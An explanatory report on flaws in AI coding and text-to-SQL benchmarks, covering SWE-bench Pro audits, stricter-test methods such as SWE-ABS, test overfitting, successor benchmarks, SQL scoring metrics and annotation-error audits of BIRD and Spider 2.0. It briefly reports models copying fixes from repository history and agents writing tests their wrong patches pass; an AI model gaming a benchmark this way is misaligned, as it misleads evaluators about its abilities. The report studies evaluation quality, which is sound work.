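OpenAI had a stake in the outcome. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to 8 July 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had done unusually badly on SWE-bench Pro in one independent index, scoring 31 points against 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. But the LessWrong audit had found similar flaws months earlier. A commenter on that post who had examined the whole set said 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

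OpenAI concluded, "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro." It did not name a replacement or publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so other researchers cannot recalculate scores without the broken tasks. Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly, and its page for the benchmark did not mention the audit as of 22 October 2026. The commenter on LessWrong had also reported the problems to the benchmark's maintainers and received no answer.

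A model can copy a fix it never saw in training, because GitHub projects come with a history of all their changes, which includes the fix unless the benchmark removes the later part. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from this history. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research institute prevents this in its own runs of the older benchmark, by deleting all history after the date of the issue and cutting off network access.

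### Wrong patches that passed

OpenAI's audits mostly looked for correct patches that the tests reject. Other researchers have looked for wrong patches that the tests accept, by writing stricter tests and running them on patches that had already passed. UTBoost, a tool that uses a language model to write extra unit tests, found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted, although it strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

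Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, got much further with a two-stage method. In the first stage, a language model writes tests for the issue. A program then traces which lines of code affect the patched lines or depend on them, and the model writes more tests for any of these lines not yet run. In the second stage, a model writes mutants of the gold patch. These are meant to be plausible wrong solutions that pass the existing tests, rather than small mechanical changes. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is wrong, and another writes tests to catch the wrong ones. If a new test rejects a mutant that the voters consider correct, a model loosens the test.

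SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 50.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues then rechecked 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The method also strengthened the tests for a similar share of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, even though that benchmark is much harder for agents.

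Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable. In one task, Django has to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 patches did not. They passed the original tests, where the password was "secret", but failed when the new test used a password that was not text, such as a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. However, the issue, as they summarise it, asks only for a change in how Django passes the password, so the stricter test arguably checks a requirement the model was never given. In that case, these rejections would be false fails.

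### Test overfitting

Because the model cannot see the hidden tests, many scaffolds have it write its own tests from the issue and use them to choose or improve its patch. The patch may pass those tests and still be wrong, which is called test overfitting. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model's own tests, but 50 of these (21.8 percent) failed the hidden tests. The rate for GPT-4o was 33.0 percent. Both models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

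Letting the model revise its work helped little. When Claude's patch and test disagreed, it could rewrite either one up to 15 times. This produced 22 more patches that passed the model's own tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. One Django task was to make the site display stored data as JSON. The revised patch handled the example in the issue but displayed nothing for data that JSON cannot represent, which should have appeared as plain text to pass the hidden test.

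Ahmed and colleagues also showed the model the hidden tests for the issue. Of the 223 Claude patches that then passed them, 13 broke something else in the project, which only the PASS_TO_PASS tests revealed. The researchers did not determine how many failures in the main experiment faulty patches caused. Since the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, some of the 21.8 percent may be correct patches that unfair tests rejected.

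### What the laboratories report, and the successors

In spring 2026, the leading laboratories still reported scores from the SWE-bench family, but with warnings. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reviews their launch announcements. OpenAI's April announcement of GPT-5.5 gave a SWE-bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorisation. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 announcement that its checks had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual.

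Both laboratories also reported results on internal benchmarks. On OpenAI's Expert-SWE, GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5 percent. A private benchmark is less likely to end up in training data, which is one reason OpenAI gave in February for investing in privately written tests. But OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it chose or checked the Expert-SWE tasks and gave no scores for other companies' models. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those from internal benchmarks, to come with an audit trail that covers what reviewers found and removed, which unstated details the tests depend on, what was done about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

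These examples end in May 2026, before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The laboratories do not seem to have agreed on a public replacement since then. Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve, and in the autumn other companies published scores for the newest models on their own benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Top score |
|---|---|---|
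| SWE-bench Verified | 12 public Python projects | 80.9%, February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | public projects with copyleft licences | 80.3%, July 2026 |
| Real-SWE | private code from companies | 38.8%, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | maintainers' own projects | 45.5%, Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 |

How a benchmark gets its task descriptions seems to strongly affect whether they include the details its tests require. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that finds tests that depend on a name, file path or exact message missing from the description. Such tests affected at least a third of the tasks in benchmarks that use release notes or a language model's summaries as descriptions, but almost none where the builders had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests. On SWE-Milestone, parts of a project with a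 hidden name or path failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of the agents, so these gaps may distort agents' scores more than their ranking.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids the problem by describing its hidden checks in the prompt. One task asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The prompt specifies that the results must match NetworkX 3.4.2 and that the program must run at least 5,000 times as fast.

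Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and leaves some requirements out of its prompts on purpose. The grading covers those that a careful programmer would work out from the code, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. OpenAI counted an unstated requirement as a flaw only if a model could not reasonably infer it, so by that standard the fairness of FrontierCode depends on its developers' judgement of what is reasonable. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. In 80 percent of the tasks, the developers changed the project's original solution before using it as the gold answer. GPT-6 Astra came second with 42.8 percent, followed by Grok 4.7 with 28.6 percent. These scores are weighted averages over many criteria, with a zero for any solution that fails an essential one, so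 they are not directly comparable with SWE-bench's share of resolved tasks.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code that the company licensed from businesses and that is not on the public internet. Typical tasks are correcting bills and calculating taxes. Ten tasks are too few to reliably distinguish models with similar scores.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, removes the dependence on internal names. The agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and its documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes 200 such tasks, from small utilities to the database SQLite. The tests compare only behaviour, so the agent may organise its code however it likes. The agent has no internet access and cannot see the original source or its history, but the programs are open source, so a model may have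 seen their code in training.

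## Spider and BIRD: database queries marked by their results

Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a model can write a single database query, which is much smaller than a patch to a software project. The model receives a question in plain language and the database's schema, which lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. It must write an SQL query whose result answers the question. The two standard benchmarks are Spider (2018) and BIRD (2023). Researchers have developed four main ways to mark the queries, and a query that passes under one can fail under another.

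### New databases, then messy ones

Most earlier text-to-SQL datasets used one database for both training and testing. Each query came with four to ten rewordings of its question, and the same query could appear in both training and testing, so a model could do well by matching a question to a memorised query. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested models on databases that did not appear in training. Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours writing its 10,181 questions and 5,693 different queries for 200 databases.

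One Spider question asks which countries in Europe have at least three car manufacturers. The query has to use joins to link the tables of countries, continents and manufacturers, keep the European rows, count the manufacturers in each country, and drop every country with fewer than three.

New databases made the task much harder. TypeSQL, a system from the same year, matched 33.0 percent of the gold queries when the training and test questions could share a database, but only 8.2 percent when all the test databases were new. The best system on new databases matched 12.4 percent.

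Spider is still tidier than most real databases. Its builders spelled out abbreviated column names, so `stu_id` became "student id". They also left out vague questions, such as which class is the most popular, and questions that need knowledge from outside the database.

*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, which was built to include some of these difficulties. It has 12,751 questions on 95 databases, with an average of 549,000 rows per database compared with about 2,000 in Spider. Many of the values are dirty, meaning they are in an awkward or inconsistent format. One database stores salaries as text with a currency sign and commas, so a query must remove these and convert the text to numbers before calculating an average.

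BIRD also supplies written background knowledge, called evidence. A question about basketball centres comes with a note that the database records this position as `pos = C`. In a Czech bank's database, accounts with weekly statements have the label `POPLATEK TYDNE`, which a model could hardly guess from the English question. About 70 percent of the questions need such an explanation. With the evidence, GPT-4's score on the test set rose from 34.88 to 54.89 percent.

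The BIRD team built 15 new databases for the test set and kept the set private to limit contamination. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) compares published results and shows how much harder BIRD is than Spider. DIN-SQL, a method that leads GPT-4 through the task in stages, scored 85.3 percent on Spider and 55.9 percent on BIRD.

### Exact match

Spider's original score, exact match, compares the text of the two queries part by part without running them. The validator splits each query into clauses, such as SELECT (which columns to return), WHERE (which rows to keep) and ORDER BY (how to sort them). It treats the contents of each clause as a set, so `SELECT name, age` matches `SELECT age, name`. With N questions, a model's queries q₁ to q_N and gold queries g₁ to g_N, the score is

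**EM = (1/N) · Σ match(qₙ, gₙ)**

where match is 1 if every clause agrees and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues also scored each type of clause separately to see where models went wrong. Every system had the most trouble with WHERE.

Exact match marks a correct query wrong if it uses a different method from the gold query. To find the date of the latest transcript, Spider's gold query sorts the dates and keeps the first. A model that writes `SELECT MAX(transcript_date)` gets the same date, but exact match marks its query wrong.

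Spider's exact-match metric can also pass wrong queries, because it does not check constants. If the question is about cars with more than 4 cylinders, a query for cars with more than 6 has the same structure and counts as a match. The Spider team ignored constants because models at the time struggled even with the structure.

### Execution accuracy

Execution accuracy runs both queries on the benchmark's database and compares the results:

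**EX = (1/N) · Σ same(qₙ, gₙ, wₙ)**

Here wₙ is the database for question n, and same is 1 if the two queries return the same result on it and 0 otherwise. A correct query now passes however the model writes it. But Yu and colleagues warned in the Spider paper that a wrong query can return the right result, for instance when both queries return nothing. BIRD's experts reduced this risk by adjusting any question whose gold query returned an empty result.

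Suppose the question is "Which students scored at least 80?" The gold query has the condition `score >= 80`, but the model writes `score > 80`:

```sql
SELECT name FROM exams WHERE score >= 80   -- gold query
SELECT name FROM exams WHERE score > 80    -- model's query
```

| Scores in the table | Gold query returns | Model's query returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 91, Ben 74, Chloe 86 | Ana, Chloe | Ana, Chloe | pass |
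| Ana 91, Ben 74, Chloe 86, Dan 80 | Ana, Chloe, Dan | Ana, Chloe | fail |

The model's query is wrong in both rows, but the first table cannot reveal it because nobody scored exactly 80.

Execution accuracy also marks some acceptable answers wrong. If the model answers the same question with `SELECT name, score`, it returns the right students, but the extra column makes the result differ from the gold answer. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a list of customers, which could reasonably be answered with IDs, names or both. Most scoring programs, however, support only one gold query.

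Row order can also cause a false fail. If the model adds `ORDER BY score`, its query returns Dan, Chloe, Ana instead of Ana, Chloe, Dan. A validator that compares the rows one by one would reject the query, even though the question did not ask for any order.

BIRD avoids this by comparing results as sets, which ignore order and repeated rows. Its builders had found that their annotators disagreed about when to remove duplicates. Ignoring order, however, lets some wrong answers pass. If a question asks for the top five students in descending order, a query that returns the right five in any order will pass. Li and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 percent of BIRD's questions depend on order.

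Ties are another source of disagreement. If two students share the top score and the question is "Who has the highest score?", a query that sorts the students and keeps one row returns one name, while a query for everyone with the maximum score returns both. BIRD has accepted either version since July 2023, according to the benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that scoring programs still handle columns, row order and empty results differently, so execution accuracy can mean slightly different things in different papers.

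### Test-suite accuracy

The obvious remedy for a lucky match is to run the queries on more databases. No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they always return the same result. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, therefore approximate the answer with a small set of databases chosen to expose likely mistakes. They prepare the set for each gold query before they see any model's answer:

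1. A program makes "neighbour" queries by changing one detail of the gold query. It might replace `>=` with `>`, change 80 to 81, or delete a condition. Spider's gold queries have 94 neighbours on average.
2. The program fills the database's tables with random data 1,000 times. Among the random values, it plants constants from the gold query and values close to them, such as 80 and 81.
3. It goes through these databases in turn and keeps one only if a neighbour returns a different result from the gold query there and no database kept so far has separated the two.
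4. The validator runs the model's query and the gold query on every database in the final set. The model passes only if the results agree on all of them.

If Sₙ is the set of databases for question n, the score is

**TS = (1/N) · Σ Π same(qₙ, gₙ, w)**

where the product Π runs over every database w in Sₙ. A single disagreement makes the product zero.

In the exam example, the second step is likely to put a score of 80 in some table, and the third step keeps a database on which `>= 80` and `> 80` give different results. The method closely resembles mutation testing, with neighbours as the mutants and databases as the tests.

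Each Spider question had 42 databases on average. Running all the gold queries on them took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. The databases distinguished more than 99 percent of the neighbours from the gold queries. Most of the rest always return the same results as the gold queries, like equivalent mutants in code. For example, a group of rows always contains at least one row, so "more than one" and "not equal to one" select the same groups.

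One neighbour that the tests missed was a real error, of the same kind as in the exam example. The gold query counts dogs younger than the average age, while the neighbour also counts dogs of exactly the average age. Random data rarely contains a dog of exactly that age, and the planted constants do not help because the average changes with the data.

Test-suite accuracy can also reject an answer that a user would accept. Zhong and colleagues describe a basketball database with one column for whether team A won and two for the scores. In real data, a query that compares the scores gives the same result as one that reads the first column. In random data, team A can be marked as the winner with the lower score, so the two queries return different results.

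### How often the marks are wrong

Zhong and colleagues used test-suite accuracy to estimate how often the older scores mismarked the queries that 21 systems wrote for Spider's 1,034 development questions. To check their method, they read 100 queries that it had accepted and exact match had rejected, and all 100 were correct. The table gives the average share of queries that received each kind of wrong mark.

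| Difficulty of the question | Exact match: false fails | Exact match: false passes | Execution on one database: false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Medium | 1.9% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Hard | 4.4% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| Extra hard | 3.2% | 1.7% | 11.0% |
| All | 2.6% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

Execution accuracy was wrong more often on harder questions. On extra-hard questions, it wrongly marked 17.6 percent of one system's queries as correct. Such errors matter most when two systems have similar scores. On these questions, four of the 21 systems each had more than three rivals that did better on execution accuracy but worse on the test suites.

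The rates come from 2020 systems on Spider's small databases and may not hold for BIRD, where a table with hundreds of thousands of rows is more likely to contain a value that exposes a mistake. The rates also cover only query structure. Spider's official score ignored constants, so for a fair comparison Zhong and colleagues accepted a query if it passed with the gold query's constants in place of its own.

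The small false-fail rate for exact match probably understates the problem for today's general-purpose models. Most of the systems in 2020 had learned from Spider's own queries and tended to write in the same style. Su and colleagues list PICARD, a later system that also trained on Spider, at 71.9 percent on exact match and 75.1 percent on execution accuracy. The gap is much larger for models that saw only three examples in the prompt. DeepSeek V3 scored 19.56 percent on exact match and 51.47 percent on execution accuracy, and GLM-4 scored 20.49 and 66.28 percent. Lucky matches at rates similar to those in the table would explain only a small part of these gaps, so most of the difference probably comes from correct queries written in an unfamiliar style.

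There is no comparable rate for false fails under execution accuracy, which depend on what a user would have accepted. Some come from mistakes in the gold queries, which the next section covers.

### BIRD's efficiency score

On a large database, two correct queries can take very different amounts of time. When Li and colleagues had specialists rewrite ten correct ChatGPT queries by hand, the new versions returned the same results in 78 percent less time on average. BIRD therefore introduced the valid efficiency score, which gives credit for speed, but only to queries with the right result:

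**VES = (1/N) · Σ same(qₙ, gₙ, wₙ) · √(T(gₙ) / T(qₙ))**

T is the time a query takes to run. A correct query that is as fast as the gold query scores 1. If it takes four times as long, it scores √(1/4), or 0.5, and if it takes a quarter of the time, it scores 2. The square root reduces the effect of extreme ratios. To reduce noise, the BIRD team ran each query 100 times on the same processor and averaged the times after removing outliers.

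The efficiency score can exceed the share of correct answers, since a correct query that runs faster than the gold query earns more than 1. GPT-4, for example, had an execution accuracy of 54.89 percent on the test set and an efficiency score of 60.77. In principle, a few very fast queries can produce a high score even when most are slow. Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly, and nine of its queries take four times as long as the gold queries while the tenth is 100 times as fast. The nine earn 0.5 each and the tenth earns 10, for an average of 1.45, or 145 percent.

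For this reason, BIRD's developers stopped using the score for new submissions in August 2024. They had already released Mini-Dev, a smaller set of 500 questions, with a revised efficiency score called R-VES and Soft-F1, which gives partial credit for results that overlap with the gold answer.

### Replacements for marking on one database

Several teams proposed better ways to check queries in 2026. The most direct successor to test suites is *ParSEval*, a demonstration system by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026). They argue that random data often misses the cases where two queries give different results, such as duplicate rows or missing values. ParSEval generates databases to expose these differences and shows the user one on which the queries disagree. For the exam question, that could be a table with a single student who scored 80.

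The user can also choose whether repeated rows count as a difference and whether the generated data must respect the links between tables. These choices affect the verdict, since a query may be wrong only on data that the real database would never allow.

Formal proof that two queries are equivalent would be stronger still, because it covers all possible databases. But Zhong and colleagues noted in 2020 that the available provers could not handle sorting or decimal comparisons, which many benchmark queries need.

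These methods all look for differences from the gold query, so they can't give credit to a reasonable answer with an extra column. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can take the question into account and accept either customer IDs or names. Hassanzadeh and colleagues, mostly at IBM, include such judges in a toolkit of more than twelve measures, along with execution accuracy and comparisons of the query text. They recommend the judges when the traditional measures fall short. But a judge can make mistakes, and it cannot prove that two queries differ, as running them on a database can.

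In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, a Google team (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for checking queries without a gold answer. The first translates the SQL back into plain language and looks for changes in meaning. In the exam example, the model's query would come back as "students who scored more than 80", which does not match the question. The second runs the query on small made-up inputs, much like unit tests.

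The methods flagged 64 percent of a leading text-to-SQL system's errors. That is too few for a validator that has to give a final mark, but the methods could still be useful in a product that can decline to answer when a query looks doubtful.

The weakness of execution accuracy also affects training, because developers often reward models for each query that returns the right result, even if it is right only by luck. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, criticise the usual reward for this and for ignoring whether the model used the background knowledge it received.

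### Scores on BIRD in 2026

The newest figures for BIRD are from late August 2026, when Zhu and colleagues reported a top leaderboard score of 82 percent. They add that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 can reach the mid-80s but cost too much for high-volume use. In June, Gemini-SQL2, a Google system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, led the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

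| System | Execution accuracy on BIRD | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54.89% | July 2023 | Li and colleagues |
| Distillery with GPT-4o | 71.83% | July 2024 | BIRD |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 70.9% | June 2026 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | about 72.8% | June 2026 | The Decoder |
| Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04% | June 2026 | The Decoder |
| Top of the leaderboard | 82% | August 2026 | Zhu and colleagues |
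| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, Claude Fable 5 | mid-80s | August 2026 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Human baseline | 92.96% | 2023 | Li and colleagues |

The scores do not all measure the same thing, because some entries are single models and others are systems that search the database, try several queries and revise them. According to Google Cloud, BIRD's separate track for single trained models restricts complex preprocessing, retrieval and agent software.

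Zhu and colleagues also trained a single model that passed the human baseline, using training data that experts had checked and a revised reward. It costs far less to run than the leading general-purpose models. The human baseline of 92.96 percent comes from data engineers and database students who had already written queries for the first eight of BIRD's ten batches of questions, with experts correcting their mistakes. The score is for their first attempts at the last two batches, before any correction. By then they had had a long time to learn the benchmark's conventions, such as which columns to return. They also had the written evidence, without which they scored 72.37 percent.

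## Spider 2.0 and the errors found in SQL answer keys

Spider 2.0 is the successor to Spider and tests the kind of query that a company's data team writes. Lei, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Spider 2.0* (2024), when methods built on GPT-4 had already reached 91.2 percent on Spider and 73.0 percent on BIRD. Their best agent solved 21.3 percent of the new tasks. Scores have since risen a great deal, but an audit published in January 2026 found errors in more than half of the questions and gold queries it checked, both in BIRD and in Spider 2.0. Correcting a sample of them changed which systems ranked highest.

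### Company-scale databases

Lei and colleagues collected 632 tasks from tutorials, forums and open-source projects, with databases from business applications such as Google Analytics and Salesforce. They kept a database only if it had more than 200 columns or a nested structure, in which one cell can hold a list or object. They also dropped any query of 50 tokens or fewer, counting each stretch of text between spaces as one token.

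| | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns per database | 27.1 | 54.2 | 812.1 |
| Tokens per gold query | 18.5 | 30.9 | 161.8 |
| Functions per gold query | 0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

The databases run on six systems, including the cloud data warehouses BigQuery and Snowflake. Each system has its own dialect of SQL, and about 86 percent of the tasks need functions specific to one dialect, such as one that measures the distance between two points on a map. Many of the original queries were on the public web, so annotators rewrote them to limit contamination. They changed surface details, such as a filter condition, in 84.2 percent of the examples and the meaning of the question in 42 percent.

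A model can hardly take in 800 columns at once and write a 160-token query in one go. Lei and colleagues therefore built Spider-Agent, which lets the model explore the database first:

1. The agent reads the question and searches the files that describe the tables.
2. It runs small queries to see what the promising columns contain.
3. It writes a full query, reads the result or the error message, and revises.
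4. It submits a final answer.

Older methods, which write a query from a prepared description of the database, almost all failed. DAIL-SQL with GPT-4o scored 57.4 percent on BIRD but 2.2 percent on the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0. Agents solved 27.4 percent of the tasks on databases without nested columns and 10.3 percent of those with them. In a sample of 300 examples, 27.6 percent of the errors came from choosing the wrong tables or columns.

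Spider 2.0 still marks queries by running them, but it allows extra columns. A result passes if it contains every column of the gold result, so a query that returns students' names and scores would pass even if the gold query returns only names. The rule also makes hedging easier, since an agent that is unsure whether a question is about gross or net sales can return both.

### Three variants and their scores

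According to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, the benchmark's website, the maintainers dropped the original setting in May 2025. Three variants remain:

- **Snow** has 547 questions, all on Snowflake. At the end of May 2026, a system called Native mini led with 90.31 percent. Spider-Agent with o1-preview, the best of the early entries, had 23.58 percent.
- **Lite** has 547 questions on BigQuery, Snowflake and SQLite. In August 2026, Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a leaderboard run by an AI company, had the company's own model first with 52.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 second with 50.6 percent.
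- **DBT** has 68 tasks in which an agent completes a project built with dbt, a tool that transforms data through many linked SQL files. JetBrains' *#1 on Spider 2.0–DBT Benchmark* (2026) describes how the company's Databao Agent took first place in February 2026. JetBrains credits better context and a stricter workflow more than the choice of model. An earlier, undated count by the investor Tunguz put the top score at 39.71 percent.

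The Snow leaderboard compares whole systems, and a team could have tuned its system to the answers. XLANG Lab released gold results in December 2024 so that teams could score themselves, although a later Spider 2.0 README offers them for only some of the examples. Su and colleagues left Spider 2.0 out of their August 2026 comparison of published text-to-SQL results because they found no directly comparable scores, and they described its scoring protocol as "still settling".

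*Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison of models because all ten ran with the same simple agent. It adapts 465 Snow tasks so that the queries call a language model inside the database, for instance to sort product reviews by type of complaint. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.3 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0 and the best open-source model scored 58.1. The gold result can change whenever Snowflake updates the underlying model, so the validator runs the gold query and the tested model's query in the same time window instead of using a stored result. Before release, the team ran each gold query at least 65 times and discarded those with unstable results.

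### BIRD-Interact and LiveSQLBench

In BIRD and Spider 2.0, the question is supposed to contain everything the model needs. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes information on purpose, so the model has to ask for it. A question might mention "urgent care" when the supplied documents lack part of the definition. Another language model plays the user and can supply what is missing. In the conversational mode, the tested model may ask only as many questions as there are planted ambiguities, plus three. The validator runs test cases on the database, because some tasks add, change or delete data and have no result table to compare. If the first query passes, the simulated user asks a follow-up that builds on it. In the conversational mode, GPT-5 completed both parts in 8.67 percent of the 600 tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 16.33 percent. In the agent mode, where the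 model decides when to ask and when to explore, GPT-5 led with 17.00 percent.

The simulated user can distort these scores by revealing part of the gold query. Ordinary simulators mishandled up to 67.4 percent of the questions they should have refused. Huo and colleagues had their simulator classify each question before replying, which cut the rate to as low as 2.7 percent.

BIRD-Interact takes its databases from LiveSQLBench, which the same team updates regularly to limit contamination. BIRD Team's *LiveSQLBench* (2025) lists 600 new tasks on 22 new databases in its September 2025 release. The questions are complete, and answers are graded with test cases. Each release's hidden test set becomes the next release's public set.

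### How the audit worked

Any comparison with a gold query depends on that query being right. In 2024, SQL experts from a team called Arcwise checked BIRD Mini-Dev and found errors in 161 of its 498 distinct examples, or about 32 percent. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited the same subset again, along with the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples whose gold queries were public. They worked in three steps:

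1. **Automatic detection.** An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 examined each example. It wrote small queries to test one assumption at a time, for up to 30 rounds, and then produced a report on whether the question was clear and the gold query correct.
2. **Manual verification.** Two people independently reviewed every example that the agent had flagged. They ran queries of their own and looked up definitions. If they disagreed, all four members of the team discussed the case.
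3. **Search for repeats.** The team looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database. For BIRD, they also added the errors that Arcwise had found.

In BIRD Mini-Dev, the agent flagged 274 examples, and the reviewers confirmed errors in 228. The third step raised the total to 263 of 498 examples, or 52.8 percent. In Spider 2.0-Snow, the reviewers confirmed errors in 70 of the 79 flagged examples, and the final total was 76 of 121, or 62.8 percent.

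At least three annotators reviewed each example in Spider 2.0. They found errors in 45 percent of the examples in the first round and 5 percent in the second, and corrected them all.

### Four kinds of error

An example can have several errors, so the shares below, which are of the flawed examples only, add up to more than 100 percent.

| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
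|---|---|---|---|
| Query does not do what the question asks | 77 (29%) | 37 (49%) | includes the limits of a range when the question excludes them |
| Query misreads the data or the schema | 152 (58%) | 44 (58%) | treats people who edited a post as its author |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 (11%) | 9 (12%) | leaves out Formula 1 drivers who finished a lap behind the leader |
| Ambiguous question | 78 (30%) | 18 (24%) | asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", which could be in either of two tables |

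One Spider 2.0 question asks for a summary of the weather within 5 kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5. In Snowflake, the function that creates a point takes the longitude first, but the annotators wrote the latitude first:

```sql
ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)   -- gold query
ST_POINT(51.5, 26.75)   -- correct order
```

One Spider 2.0 question is about the weather at a point in the Persian Gulf, but its gold query swaps latitude and longitude and looks for weather in north-western Ukraine. An agent that puts the coordinates in the right order is marked wrong. Four other gold queries leave out the last day of a period because Snowflake converts the end date to midnight at the start of that day.

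A BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The gold query sorts the schools by K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten, and the evidence supplied with the question also wrongly equates grades 1 through 12 with K-12. A model that follows the evidence passes, while one that subtracts the kindergarten pupils may fail. A flawed example does not always lead to a wrong mark, because the gold query can still name the right school if kindergarten doesn't affect the order.

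### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

To measure how much the errors affect scores, Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's public development set. They corrected 48 of them, changing the SQL in 41, the wording of the question in 19 and the evidence in 17.

One question requires finding the driver with the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The gold query sorted lap times stored as text, so a lap of 11 minutes would count as faster than one of 2 minutes. No lap in the database exposed the mistake, so Jin and colleagues added one of 11 minutes. They also rewrote the question because it didn't specify the year of the race or whether to return the driver's name or ID.

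They then ran all 16 open-source systems on the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce, on both the original and the corrected questions. Twelve scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. The order changed a good deal:

| System | Place on the original questions | Place on the corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
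| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent. It was newly marked correct on 12 questions where only the gold query had been corrected, and on 11 of these its original query already matched the corrected one. Five of the 12 gold queries had left out the keyword `DISTINCT` when counting, so they could count the same item more than once. SFT CodeS-15B, a model trained specifically for text-to-SQL, fell from 56 to 52 percent. It lost two marks for leaving out `DISTINCT` where the annotators had also left it out. It may have learned this omission from similar training data.

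On average, 16.4 of a system's 100 marks changed from wrong to right and 8.0 changed from right to wrong. The original questions therefore produced about twice as many apparent false fails as false passes.

Jin and colleagues summarised the change in order with Spearman's rank correlation:

**r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))**

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's places in two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represented the full set fairly well. The correlation between the original and corrected questions' rankings was only 0.32. With 16 systems, that corresponds to a Σd² of about 460. OpenSearch-SQL, GSR and MAC-SQL each moved nine places and together account for 243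 of that total.

### How far to trust the error rates

The headline rates count an ambiguous question as an error even if the gold query reflects a reasonable reading of it. Excluding every ambiguous example leaves 185 of 498 examples with errors in BIRD Mini-Dev (37 percent) and 58 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (48 percent). These figures are minimums because some ambiguous examples have other errors too. The counts also depend slightly on judgement. An earlier version of the study, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, gave 66.1 percent for Spider 2.0-Snow, or four more examples than the later count.

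The audit may also have missed errors, because people did not review the examples that the agent had passed, except when looking for repeats. The agent had overlooked 23 of Arcwise's 161 errors.

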